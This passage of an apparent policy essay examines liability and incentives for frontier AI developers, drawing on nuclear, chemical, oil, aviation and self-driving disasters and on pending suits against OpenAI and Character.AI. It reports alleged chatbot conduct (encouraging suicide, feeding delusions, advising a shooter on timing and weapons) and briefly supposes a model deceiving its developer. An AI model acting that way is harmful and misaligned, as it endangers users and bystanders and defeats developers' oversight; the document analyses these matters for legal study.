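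A good compensation fund would be harder to design for frontier AI than for vaccines. Vaccine injuries are rare but regular, so officials can use past claims to judge how large a tax the fund needs. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and one disaster could empty a fund built from small yearly payments. The danger of losing the product also seems smaller for AI. Only one company was left making the whooping cough vaccine, whereas several developers sell frontier models. If one withdrew a useful service, another might well offer it, unless liability drove them all away.

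### What keeps a certified developer careful

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Bruesewitz* also raised a problem that applies to any safe harbour. She argued that without lawsuits over design, nobody would make manufacturers keep up with scientific advances, because federal regulators approve a vaccine without requiring the safest possible design. Manufacturers still introduced a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects in the 1990s, after the 1986 law. But Japan had been using that type of vaccine since 1981, so the American change doesn't show how hard manufacturers would have looked for a safer vaccine if none had existed.

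The California Senate Judiciary Committee similarly objected that, under the original SB 813, a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. Businesses using the model would even have a reason not to examine it, since they would be liable only for intentional misconduct. Suppose a developer learns of a new danger after certification and could prevent $20 million in expected harm with a $5 million repair. If a written warning gives victims a 60% chance of winning, the repair saves the developer $12 million in expected damages, so the developer makes it. With complete immunity, the repair saves the developer nothing. With a presumption that cuts the victims' chance to 40%, the repair still saves $8 million, which is more than it costs.

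Supporters of certification answer that the certifier would keep raising the standard. A group of academics and civil society experts who backed the bill argued that independent experts could update requirements faster than a traditional agency. Under the bill, each certifier needed a plan for how developers would disclose new risks, how it would deal with violations, and which updates would need a new certificate. The attorney general could shut down a certifier if a model it had approved caused significant harm, so the certifier would have its own business to protect. The committee worried that certifiers would still compete for clients by lowering their standards. Ball's framework has safeguards against this, including government oversight of the certifiers, but they work only if officials can recognise a weak certifier before an accident happens.

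Ball also responds that society gives up little by limiting liability for catastrophes. He says that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. If so, even a modest set of mandatory precautions could prevent more disasters than the threat of a lawsuit.

But Ball's certification is voluntary, so the safe harbour it offers works best where developers would otherwise have good reason to fear being sued. In the example of the $40 billion accident, a careless developer expected to pay at most $96 million in damages, since the expected harm was $400 million and victims had a 24% chance of winning. It would refuse a certificate that required the $100 million safety measure, unless protection from smaller, everyday claims made up the difference. If victims had an even chance of winning, escaping liability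 would be worth $200 million, and a certifier could demand much more.

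## The view that only a disaster changes conduct, and what past disasters changed

Ball suspects that managers avoid thinking about catastrophic losses. Some people go further and expect neither lawsuits nor legislators to change how frontier developers behave until something terrible happens. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the chief executive of an AI company told Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate. Russell won't name the executive. In a later conversation, which Gilman describes in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell explained that the executive feared governments would otherwise stay out until something bigger and irreversible happened.

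Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, expects such an event soon. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his prediction in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He imagined an attack that people could recover from but not ignore, such as one that causes a huge power failure or cripples the financial system.

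Neither man wants to wait for a disaster. Hinton wants an independent authority to approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for American medicines. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he says that thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, showed that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it." Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, after the disaster. But the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the earlier rules, because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, demanded better evidence that it was safe.

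### Why a rival can matter more than a lawsuit

A new model can bring in revenue within weeks, and customers can switch to a rival's better model as soon as it comes out. A lawsuit may take years. If a company's investors expect a 20% annual return, a $1 billion judgment due in six years is equivalent to a cost of about $335 million today.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that this competition probably distorts developers' decisions at least as much as their inability to pay for a catastrophe, which he had earlier treated as the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is an appeal to intuition, but some executives' statements support it. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, quotes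 Musk as saying that he dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that it was now "pedal to the metal." According to Gilman, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else agreed to stop.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out why fear of a catastrophe might not slow such a race. Two players each choose whether to deploy a very powerful system first or let the other do it. With probability π, the system is safe and produces a prize worth V. The follower gets a share S of the prize and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. The leader also pays I to build and deploy the system. Their expected payoffs are

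Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both players suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so D cancels out when a player compares leading with following. It is better to lead whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I

however large D is.

Suppose the system has a 90% chance of being safe, the leader takes the $100 billion prize, deployment costs $50 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. The leader expects $90 billion from the prize, minus $100 billion from the catastrophe and $50 billion in deployment costs, for a net loss of $60 billion. But the follower expects to lose $100 billion. Each player therefore hurries to deploy first, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

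Damages can change this because only the leader pays them. In the example, the leader would rather follow if it would also have to pay more than $400 billion in damages after a catastrophe. Tan calculates that damages would have to be 2D, or $2 trillion, to stop the leader from deploying whenever the two players together would lose. If a court could collect at most $50 billion, liability would reduce the leader's expected payoff by only $5 billion.

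Tan would therefore have the developer deposit money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. He says the developer would lose the deposit whether or not a catastrophe followed, but in his formula it loses the deposit only if one does. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of just over $40 billion would deter the leader in the example. His proposal is therefore more practical than his figures suggest, though $40 billion is still a very large deposit.

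The model fits a race between countries for military dominance better than it fits today's AI market, where several developers sell similar models and the one that comes second still gets something. If the follower expected a quarter of the prize, following would cost it $77.5 billion and leading would cost it $82.5 billion, so it would rather follow even without liability. The model also assumes that if one player holds back, the other will deploy a system that is just as dangerous. Tan discusses an alternative by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts, and restraint can last if the danger exceeds the advantage of being first.

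Even so, lawsuits leave an important part of the problem unaddressed because, as Weil accepts, nobody can sue a developer for making its rivals hurry. Tan's argument also counts against the view that a disaster would make developers more careful. He predicts that "warning shots", disasters that humanity survives, won't slow the race, because the prize for winning will be as large as before. To slow it, a disaster would have to change developers' incentives, perhaps by leading governments to impose rules on all of them.

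### How a first disaster could change behaviour

People easily discount a danger that nobody has seen. Trout summarises psychological research in which people treat very small probabilities as zero, think they are safer than average, and judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember one. Managers have the same biases. He adds that older companies in mature industries that have experienced catastrophes tend to manage these risks better, though this may be partly because more careless companies didn't survive. Minor accidents seem to have less effect. *What Comes After Harm?* found design changes after only 10.57% of the recorded AI incidents it examined, although companies may have made other changes privately.

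A disaster can change a company's calculations even without a new law. The safety measure described earlier costs $100 million and halves the risk of a $40 billion accident. If managers think the risk is 0.1% and victims have a 24% chance of winning, the measure saves the company $4.8 million in expected damages. If a rival then causes a similar accident, managers may raise their estimate of the risk to 1%. They also couldn't plausibly tell a jury that such an accident was unforeseeable, which might raise the victims' chance of winning to 60%. The measure would then save $120 million in expected damages, so the company would pay for it.

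Others may also respond to a disaster. Insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover, and investors can sell shares across the industry. Legislators can pass rules that had no chance of passing before. Companies may start to check on their rivals, because customers and governments could punish all of them for one company's accident. Executives who see a counterpart lose his job may worry about their own. Past disasters produced very different combinations of these responses.

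### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no measurable effect on the health of people nearby.

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators made the same mistake. The core did not melt, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned in writing that the mistake could damage the core of a reactor at full power, but the company sent operators no new instructions before Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse was the sort of near miss that Weil wants to use as a warning, but nobody was injured,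 so there was no one to bring a lawsuit.

Within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of inspectors, including staff from other utilities, to every American nuclear plant about every two years. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades privately with the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. Utilities also risk a financial sanction if they leave, because their mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO, as Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. He lists peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of regulation as the reasons self-regulation worked.

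INPO could also threaten executives' careers. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's top executives soon left.

The improvement lasted. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. Over the same period, average output rose from 56% of capacity to 88%. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the Commission also imposed many new rules and a reliable reactor makes more money. There were still lapses. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

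Lawsuits seem to have had little to do with how nuclear utilities changed after Three Mile Island. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the cleanup cost about $1 billion and the owner lost a nearly new reactor. Every other nuclear utility could see that an accident might destroy its own plant. An AI developer faces less of this pressure, because its data centres would remain intact if someone used its model to help attack a power grid.

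Hinton compares the intrusions by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 to Three Mile Island, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, describes AI companies as hostages of one another and recommends the nuclear industry as a model. But most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies, so they could teach each other how to run a reactor without losing customers. A frontier developer that shows a rival how it makes its models safer may also reveal how to improve their performance.

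Friedman would use the law to give AI companies a shared interest in safety before a disaster. If one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest, with the riskier companies paying more. Each would then have a financial reason to inspect its competitors. The plan still depends on the victims winning their case against the developer that caused the catastrophe.

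### Bhopal

One night in December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released about 40 tons of toxic gas over the city. The Indian government eventually counted more than 5,000 deaths, and other estimates are much higher. Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant, spent about $5 million on safety improvements at a similar plant in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985, that plant also leaked toxic chemicals, and about 135 people went to the hospital.

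The Bhopal lawsuits did not ruin Union Carbide. An American judge sent the cases to India, and the company settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million. Its shares rose on the news. Congress and American regulators acted more forcefully. In 1986 Congress required companies to report how much toxic material they released, and in 1992 regulators introduced detailed rules for preventing chemical accidents.

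The American chemical industry's main trade association also launched Responsible Care, a set of mandatory safety and environmental codes for its members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates it to 1989 and attributes it to the industry's poor public image. Jennifer Nash compared several trade associations' environmental codes and found such codes only in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. As with nuclear power, one company's failure could hurt all the others. But Lenox points out that each company is also tempted to benefit from the better reputation while letting the others pay for it.

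In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used the new public reports to compare the toxic emissions of Responsible Care members and non-members between 1987 and 1996. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. In its first decade, the programme had no compulsory outside inspections, and the association didn't expel members for poor performance. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. In some later comparisons, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to that of similar plants outside the programme.

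These results concern routine pollution, so they don't prove that members did nothing to prevent another Bhopal. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said the industry had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks. Lenox agreed that the industry was getting cleaner, but he attributed this mostly to public pressure and more efficient production.

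### Deepwater Horizon

In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. BP had another serious accident in April 2010, when its well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

Government, investors and the oil industry all responded quickly to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout. The government suspended deepwater drilling in May and soon replaced the agency that had overseen it. BP lost about half its market value within ten weeks, and by the end of July its chief executive, Tony Hayward, had agreed to step down. Four rival companies announced plans for a $1 billion system to contain deepwater blowouts, a system the industry should arguably have built before drilling deepwater wells.

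Liability also had more effect after the Deepwater Horizon spill than in the other cases. A federal statute limited damages for an offshore spill to $75 million, but the limit didn't apply to gross negligence, and BP said it wouldn't invoke it. In 2014 a judge found BP grossly negligent. The disaster eventually cost the company more than $60 billion in cleanup, penalties and compensation, and other oil companies learned that one well could cost them that much. BP could pay because it owned valuable oil fields.

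The political response didn't last as well. Congress never passed a major offshore safety law or abolished the damages limit. A presidential commission recommended an independent safety institute modelled on INPO, but the industry put its new safety centre inside its own trade association. The government issued its main well-control rule in 2016, six years after the blowout, and the Trump administration relaxed parts of it in 2019.

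### Two Boeing crashes

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had made the plane's new flight-control software repeatedly push its nose down. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond, and Boeing began to redesign the software, but the planes kept flying. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019 the same software contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia, which killed 157 people.

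After the Lion Air crash, neither Boeing nor the FAA could claim the danger was unforeseeable, and Boeing knew that the victims' families would sue. But investors weren't worried, and Boeing's shares reached a record high nine days before the second crash. Competition also gave Boeing reasons not to act more drastically. It had developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that AI companies can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. Boeing's first response fits that description, since it issued a bulletin and started work on a fix while passengers remained in danger.

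The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash and kept it grounded in the US for 20 months. Boeing lost roughly $20 billion and fired its chief executive. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety and settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules for approving new aircraft.

Boeing fixed the 737 MAX's software after two fatal crashes, but its manufacturing was still careless. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had failed to reinstall the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, but the FAA limited Boeing's production, and another chief executive soon announced his departure.

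### Uber and Cruise

Self-driving cars are the closest of these examples to frontier AI. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software hadn't been designed to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking and cut the number of people supervising each car from two to one.

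Uber suspended its self-driving tests immediately and settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no court ruled on whether it had been negligent. When it returned to public roads nine months later, each car had two supervisors again and working emergency brakes. It sold the business in 2020.

Uber's accident didn't make its competitor Cruise careful enough. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying in part that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped all driving, its chief executive resigned, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

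State and federal fines over the accident came to about $2.1 million, and press reports put the injured woman's settlement at around $10 million. Losing its permit hurt the company much more. The accident was far smaller than a mass-casualty incident, so a company can change its conduct, or lose its business, without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

California's and New York's AI laws don't require a similar permit to release a frontier model, but the federal government can still intervene. Gilman says the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after its release because of the model's hacking capabilities, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later.

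### When an industry wins protection instead

A disaster can also lead legislators to rescue an industry. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers moved to cancel much of the airlines' coverage, and investors expected enormous lawsuits from the families of people killed on the ground. Within eleven days, Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and limited their liability for the attacks to their existing insurance.

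Congress also created a fund for victims, which paid just over $7 billion of public money to people who gave up the right to sue the airlines. About 97% of the families of those killed chose the fund. In 2003 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the remaining lawsuits proceed and rejected the argument that the airlines couldn't have foreseen hijackers crashing planes. All of the death and injury suits eventually settled, so no jury decided whether airport screening had been careless.

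Flying still became more secure, because the government took over passenger screening and required stronger cockpit doors. The airlines' liability protection therefore did little harm to safety. Congress could identify the necessary precautions and who should carry them out, but it may not be able to do so after an AI disaster.

Gun makers won protection after a wave of lawsuits rather than a single disaster. From 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued the industry over the costs of gun violence. In 2000 Smith & Wesson, a leading handgun maker, agreed to change its designs and sales practices to end some of the suits. Many gun owners boycotted the company, and the next year its parent sold it for $15 million, after buying it for $112 million in 1987. Other manufacturers didn't follow Smith & Wesson's example.

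In 2005 Congress barred most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products. It left exceptions for defective guns and for companies that knowingly break sales or marketing laws. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception to win a $73 million settlement in 2022. But Congress required little in return except that dealers supply a lock or other safety device with each handgun, and manufacturers kept their protection without any safety measure comparable to the nuclear industry's INPO or the airport security introduced after 9/11.

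Frontier developers could make both industries' arguments. After a catastrophe, they might say that lawsuits would bankrupt companies the country needs in its competition with China. Illinois has already considered shielding developers from suits over catastrophic harm. If Congress passed such a law after a disaster, the victims could lose their claims while other developers were waiting to see the damages.

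### What made the changes last

The nuclear and chemical industries both set up safety programmes because they feared the public and the government, but only the nuclear programme clearly worked. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) visited plants, and utilities that ignored them risked losing their insurance and their executives risked losing their jobs. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, could adopt its codes and carry on much as before. Bad publicity was probably enough to start both programmes, but sanctions kept the nuclear utilities careful after the public lost interest.

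How quickly governments acted depended heavily on whether a regulator already had the power to do so. California could stop Cruise in 22 days because the company needed a permit, and the FAA could ground the 737 MAX in three days because it had authority over every plane in the US fleet. New safety laws took nearly two years to pass after Bhopal and after the Ethiopian crash. Developers could release several frontier models in that time, and no regulator could recall weights already published.

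Some precautions were also easier to enforce than others. Airlines could install a stronger door and Boeing could rewrite software, and an inspector could check that they had. BP's carelessness before Deepwater Horizon and Boeing's missing bolts reflected how the companies worked, which was harder to fix with a single rule. After a disaster caused by a frontier developer leaving a server unprotected, rivals could protect theirs within days. But if the model had deceived its developer in a way that nobody knew how to prevent, rivals would have no repair to copy, and only a rule or a very large expected bill would give them a reason to stop using similar models.

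These cases all come from industries where something went wrong, so they cannot show that a disaster is necessary to change conduct. They leave out companies that became careful in time to prevent one. The powers that worked best after an accident, such as permits and inspections with real penalties, could also exist before one.

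## Whether injured people can win, and how soon

As of early December 2026, no court seems to have held a frontier developer liable for a death or injury involving one of its models. Dozens of people have sued, most of them over OpenAI's ChatGPT. Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from the plaintiffs' complaints, whose allegations no jury has yet tested.

### The first chatbot suits

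In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed what her lawyers call the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February. She alleges that a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. The company behind it, Character Technologies, argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument, "at least for now," as the Associated Press put it. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system that runs these chatbots.)

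Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let the claims about defective design and missing warnings proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about how it worked, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Mondaq describes the product question as still open because the case settled before the court reached the merits. The parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The settlement included Google, which had licensed Character's technology and hired its founders. Other plaintiffs can cite Conway's ruling, but it doesn't bind other judges, and she was deciding only a motion to dismiss.

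Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, about four months after his death. OpenAI answered in November that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused the harm, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raines' case with eleven others before one court and paused all twelve until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and Adam's father had opposed it. Coordination saves courts from deciding the same point twelve times, but it made the Raines, who had sued early, wait for the others.

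Five of the eight cases in the original request to consolidate involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In July, lawyers told the new judge that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could stretch for years. As of December 1, the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

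One of the twelve cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his paranoid delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued separately in federal court in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit because it overlapped with the state one. Legal Newsline reports that he refused in April 2026 because whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against others may be a different question from whether it encouraged suicide. He didn't decide whether either claim was sound.

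### Tumbler Ridge

The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are the closest so far to a mass-casualty case. In June 2025, OpenAI's safety system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account but didn't call the police, because it concluded that the conversations didn't show an imminent and credible risk, its threshold for doing so. Van Rootselaar later opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

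The two sides disagree about what OpenAI's staff knew. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). In September, other plaintiffs claimed that executives had put the company's image ahead of safety. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors had played a part (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Altman published a letter in April regretting that the company hadn't alerted the police, but that isn't an admission of negligence.

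The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter had critically wounded, filed the first suit within a month, in British Columbia's Supreme Court (CBC News, *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*). On April 29, the families of seven victims, including Maya's, sued OpenAI in federal court in California (Sagan, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI*). They sought US$1 billion (CP24, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge families seek US$1 billion in OpenAI lawsuit*).

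Mediation between the two sides had failed by September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away and called this inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Witnesses to the shooting brought 30 more suits that week. Kwon said the company would keep engaging in good faith. Later that month the province sued too, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not alerting the police. A local school district also sued, and by November the federal court had 41 cases.

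On November 18, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41. It argued that it had no duty to call the police, that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. It also said that Van Rootselaar's use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the shooting, and that none of her 10,000-plus messages mentioned the school.

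Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley hasn't yet ruled on those arguments. In her most important decision so far, on December 3, she largely refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat records sealed. OpenAI had made the request partly to protect a Canadian police investigation, but she pointed out that no Canadian authority had formally asked her for secrecy, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She let the parties redact one name and any working instructions for explosives or other weapons, and told them to file the rest of the complaints publicly by December 8. They still have to agree on what to redact in the full logs.

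A regulator hasn't obtained OpenAI's documents any faster. British Columbia's privacy commissioner first asked the company for information in February and ordered it to comply in September. In October OpenAI asked a court to review the order, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### The Florida shooting and the states' suits

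In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. According to PBS, state authorities say ChatGPT told the suspect what time and place would endanger the most people, and which gun and ammunition to use. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI and said the company knew something like this would happen. Reese Gourley, a survivor, also sued the company in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

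OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suits over the FSU shooting. It argued that it couldn't have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a later filing, it said that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs revised their complaints, and on November 25 OpenAI told the court that the new versions still failed (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the revised complaints yet.

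Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. In September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight and to bar minors from ChatGPT. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes his argument that OpenAI had already endorsed such a restraint, since Altman had called for the industry to slow down.

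On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts. Kris Kobach, the Kansas attorney general, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). The states mainly accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by calling ChatGPT safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged violence and suicide. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

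The states have an advantage over plaintiffs suing for negligence, because a state that proves a company misled consumers can generally win penalties and a court order without proving that the deception caused any particular death. The states' suits can also address dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. Iowa includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Arkansas wants the court to restrict advanced testing and work on self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. A judge may well hesitate to halt a company's research under a law about misleading advertising, but officials have already used such laws to win a $942 million settlement from Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI,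 Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The settlement came in August 2026, almost three years after 42 attorneys general sued the company in 2023.

### The duty to protect strangers

American law usually doesn't require anyone to stop another person committing a crime. An important exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who should recognise such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Mark Stacey, the husband of a victim of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty. OpenAI answers that it isn't a psychotherapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

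OpenAI may have a better argument that the threat was too vague. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed one. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he hadn't threatened a specific child. If Van Rootselaar never named the school, her victims were no easier to identify than that child.

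The plaintiffs can avoid this problem if they show that ChatGPT made the danger worse. A company whose own conduct adds to a risk owes a duty of reasonable care, whoever the victims turn out to be. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road and killed him. California's Supreme Court held the station liable because it should have foreseen the race. If the chat logs contain encouragement or help with planning, the case looks more like *Weirum*, but if OpenAI merely saw a threat and stayed silent, *Thompson* is a serious obstacle.

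There is also a practical objection to making OpenAI liable for its silence. The company might monitor fewer conversations, much as a developer might avoid testing, or it might report thousands of harmless users to the police.

Hand's formula compares the burden of those reports with the harm they would prevent. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts as worrying as Van Rootselaar's, and ten of the users will commit attacks that each do $100 million in harm. If calling the police stops half of the attacks, reporting everyone prevents $500 million in harm, or $50,000 per report. A reasonable developer would then make the calls unless the burden of each one, in police time and distress to innocent people, exceeded $50,000. On those figures, a threshold of *imminent* risk looks too strict. But if only one of the 10,000 users is dangerous, each report prevents just $5,000 in harm, and a decision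 not to report is easier to defend.

### Causation through someone else's act

To win on the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs must also show that a call would probably have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to do something in June 2025 that still made a difference eight months later, such as removing guns from the home. OpenAI has already told the court that the case involves local police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, which suggests it will blame other institutions.

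In the Florida suits, the company can argue that the suspect could have found out when campus was busy without ChatGPT. The plaintiffs can reply that a system that gathers the answers and fits them to one person's plan gives more help than a search engine. The gunman's crime does not automatically excuse the developer, just as a thief's crime would not if the developer had guarded its model's weights carelessly.

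Courts traditionally treated suicide, like a stranger's crime, as an independent act that broke the causal chain. Many now make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. The Raines can argue that a chatbot's safeguards exist partly to protect users who are thinking of suicide, so OpenAI can hardly call their son's death the result of unforeseeable misuse.

Even a winning plaintiff may collect only part of the loss from the developer. Under California law, jurors divide the blame, and each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering, though it can owe all of the medical bills and lost earnings. If a jury set a family's pain and suffering damages at $50 million and assigned 20% of the blame to the developer, the developer would owe $10 million of those damages. This weakens deterrence when the developer could have prevented the entire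 harm.

### Products, speech and Section 230

OpenAI says in both shooting cases that ChatGPT is a constantly changing online service rather than a product. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) partly supports this. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot doesn't exactly fit either description, because its developer doesn't write each answer but does train and test the system that produces it.

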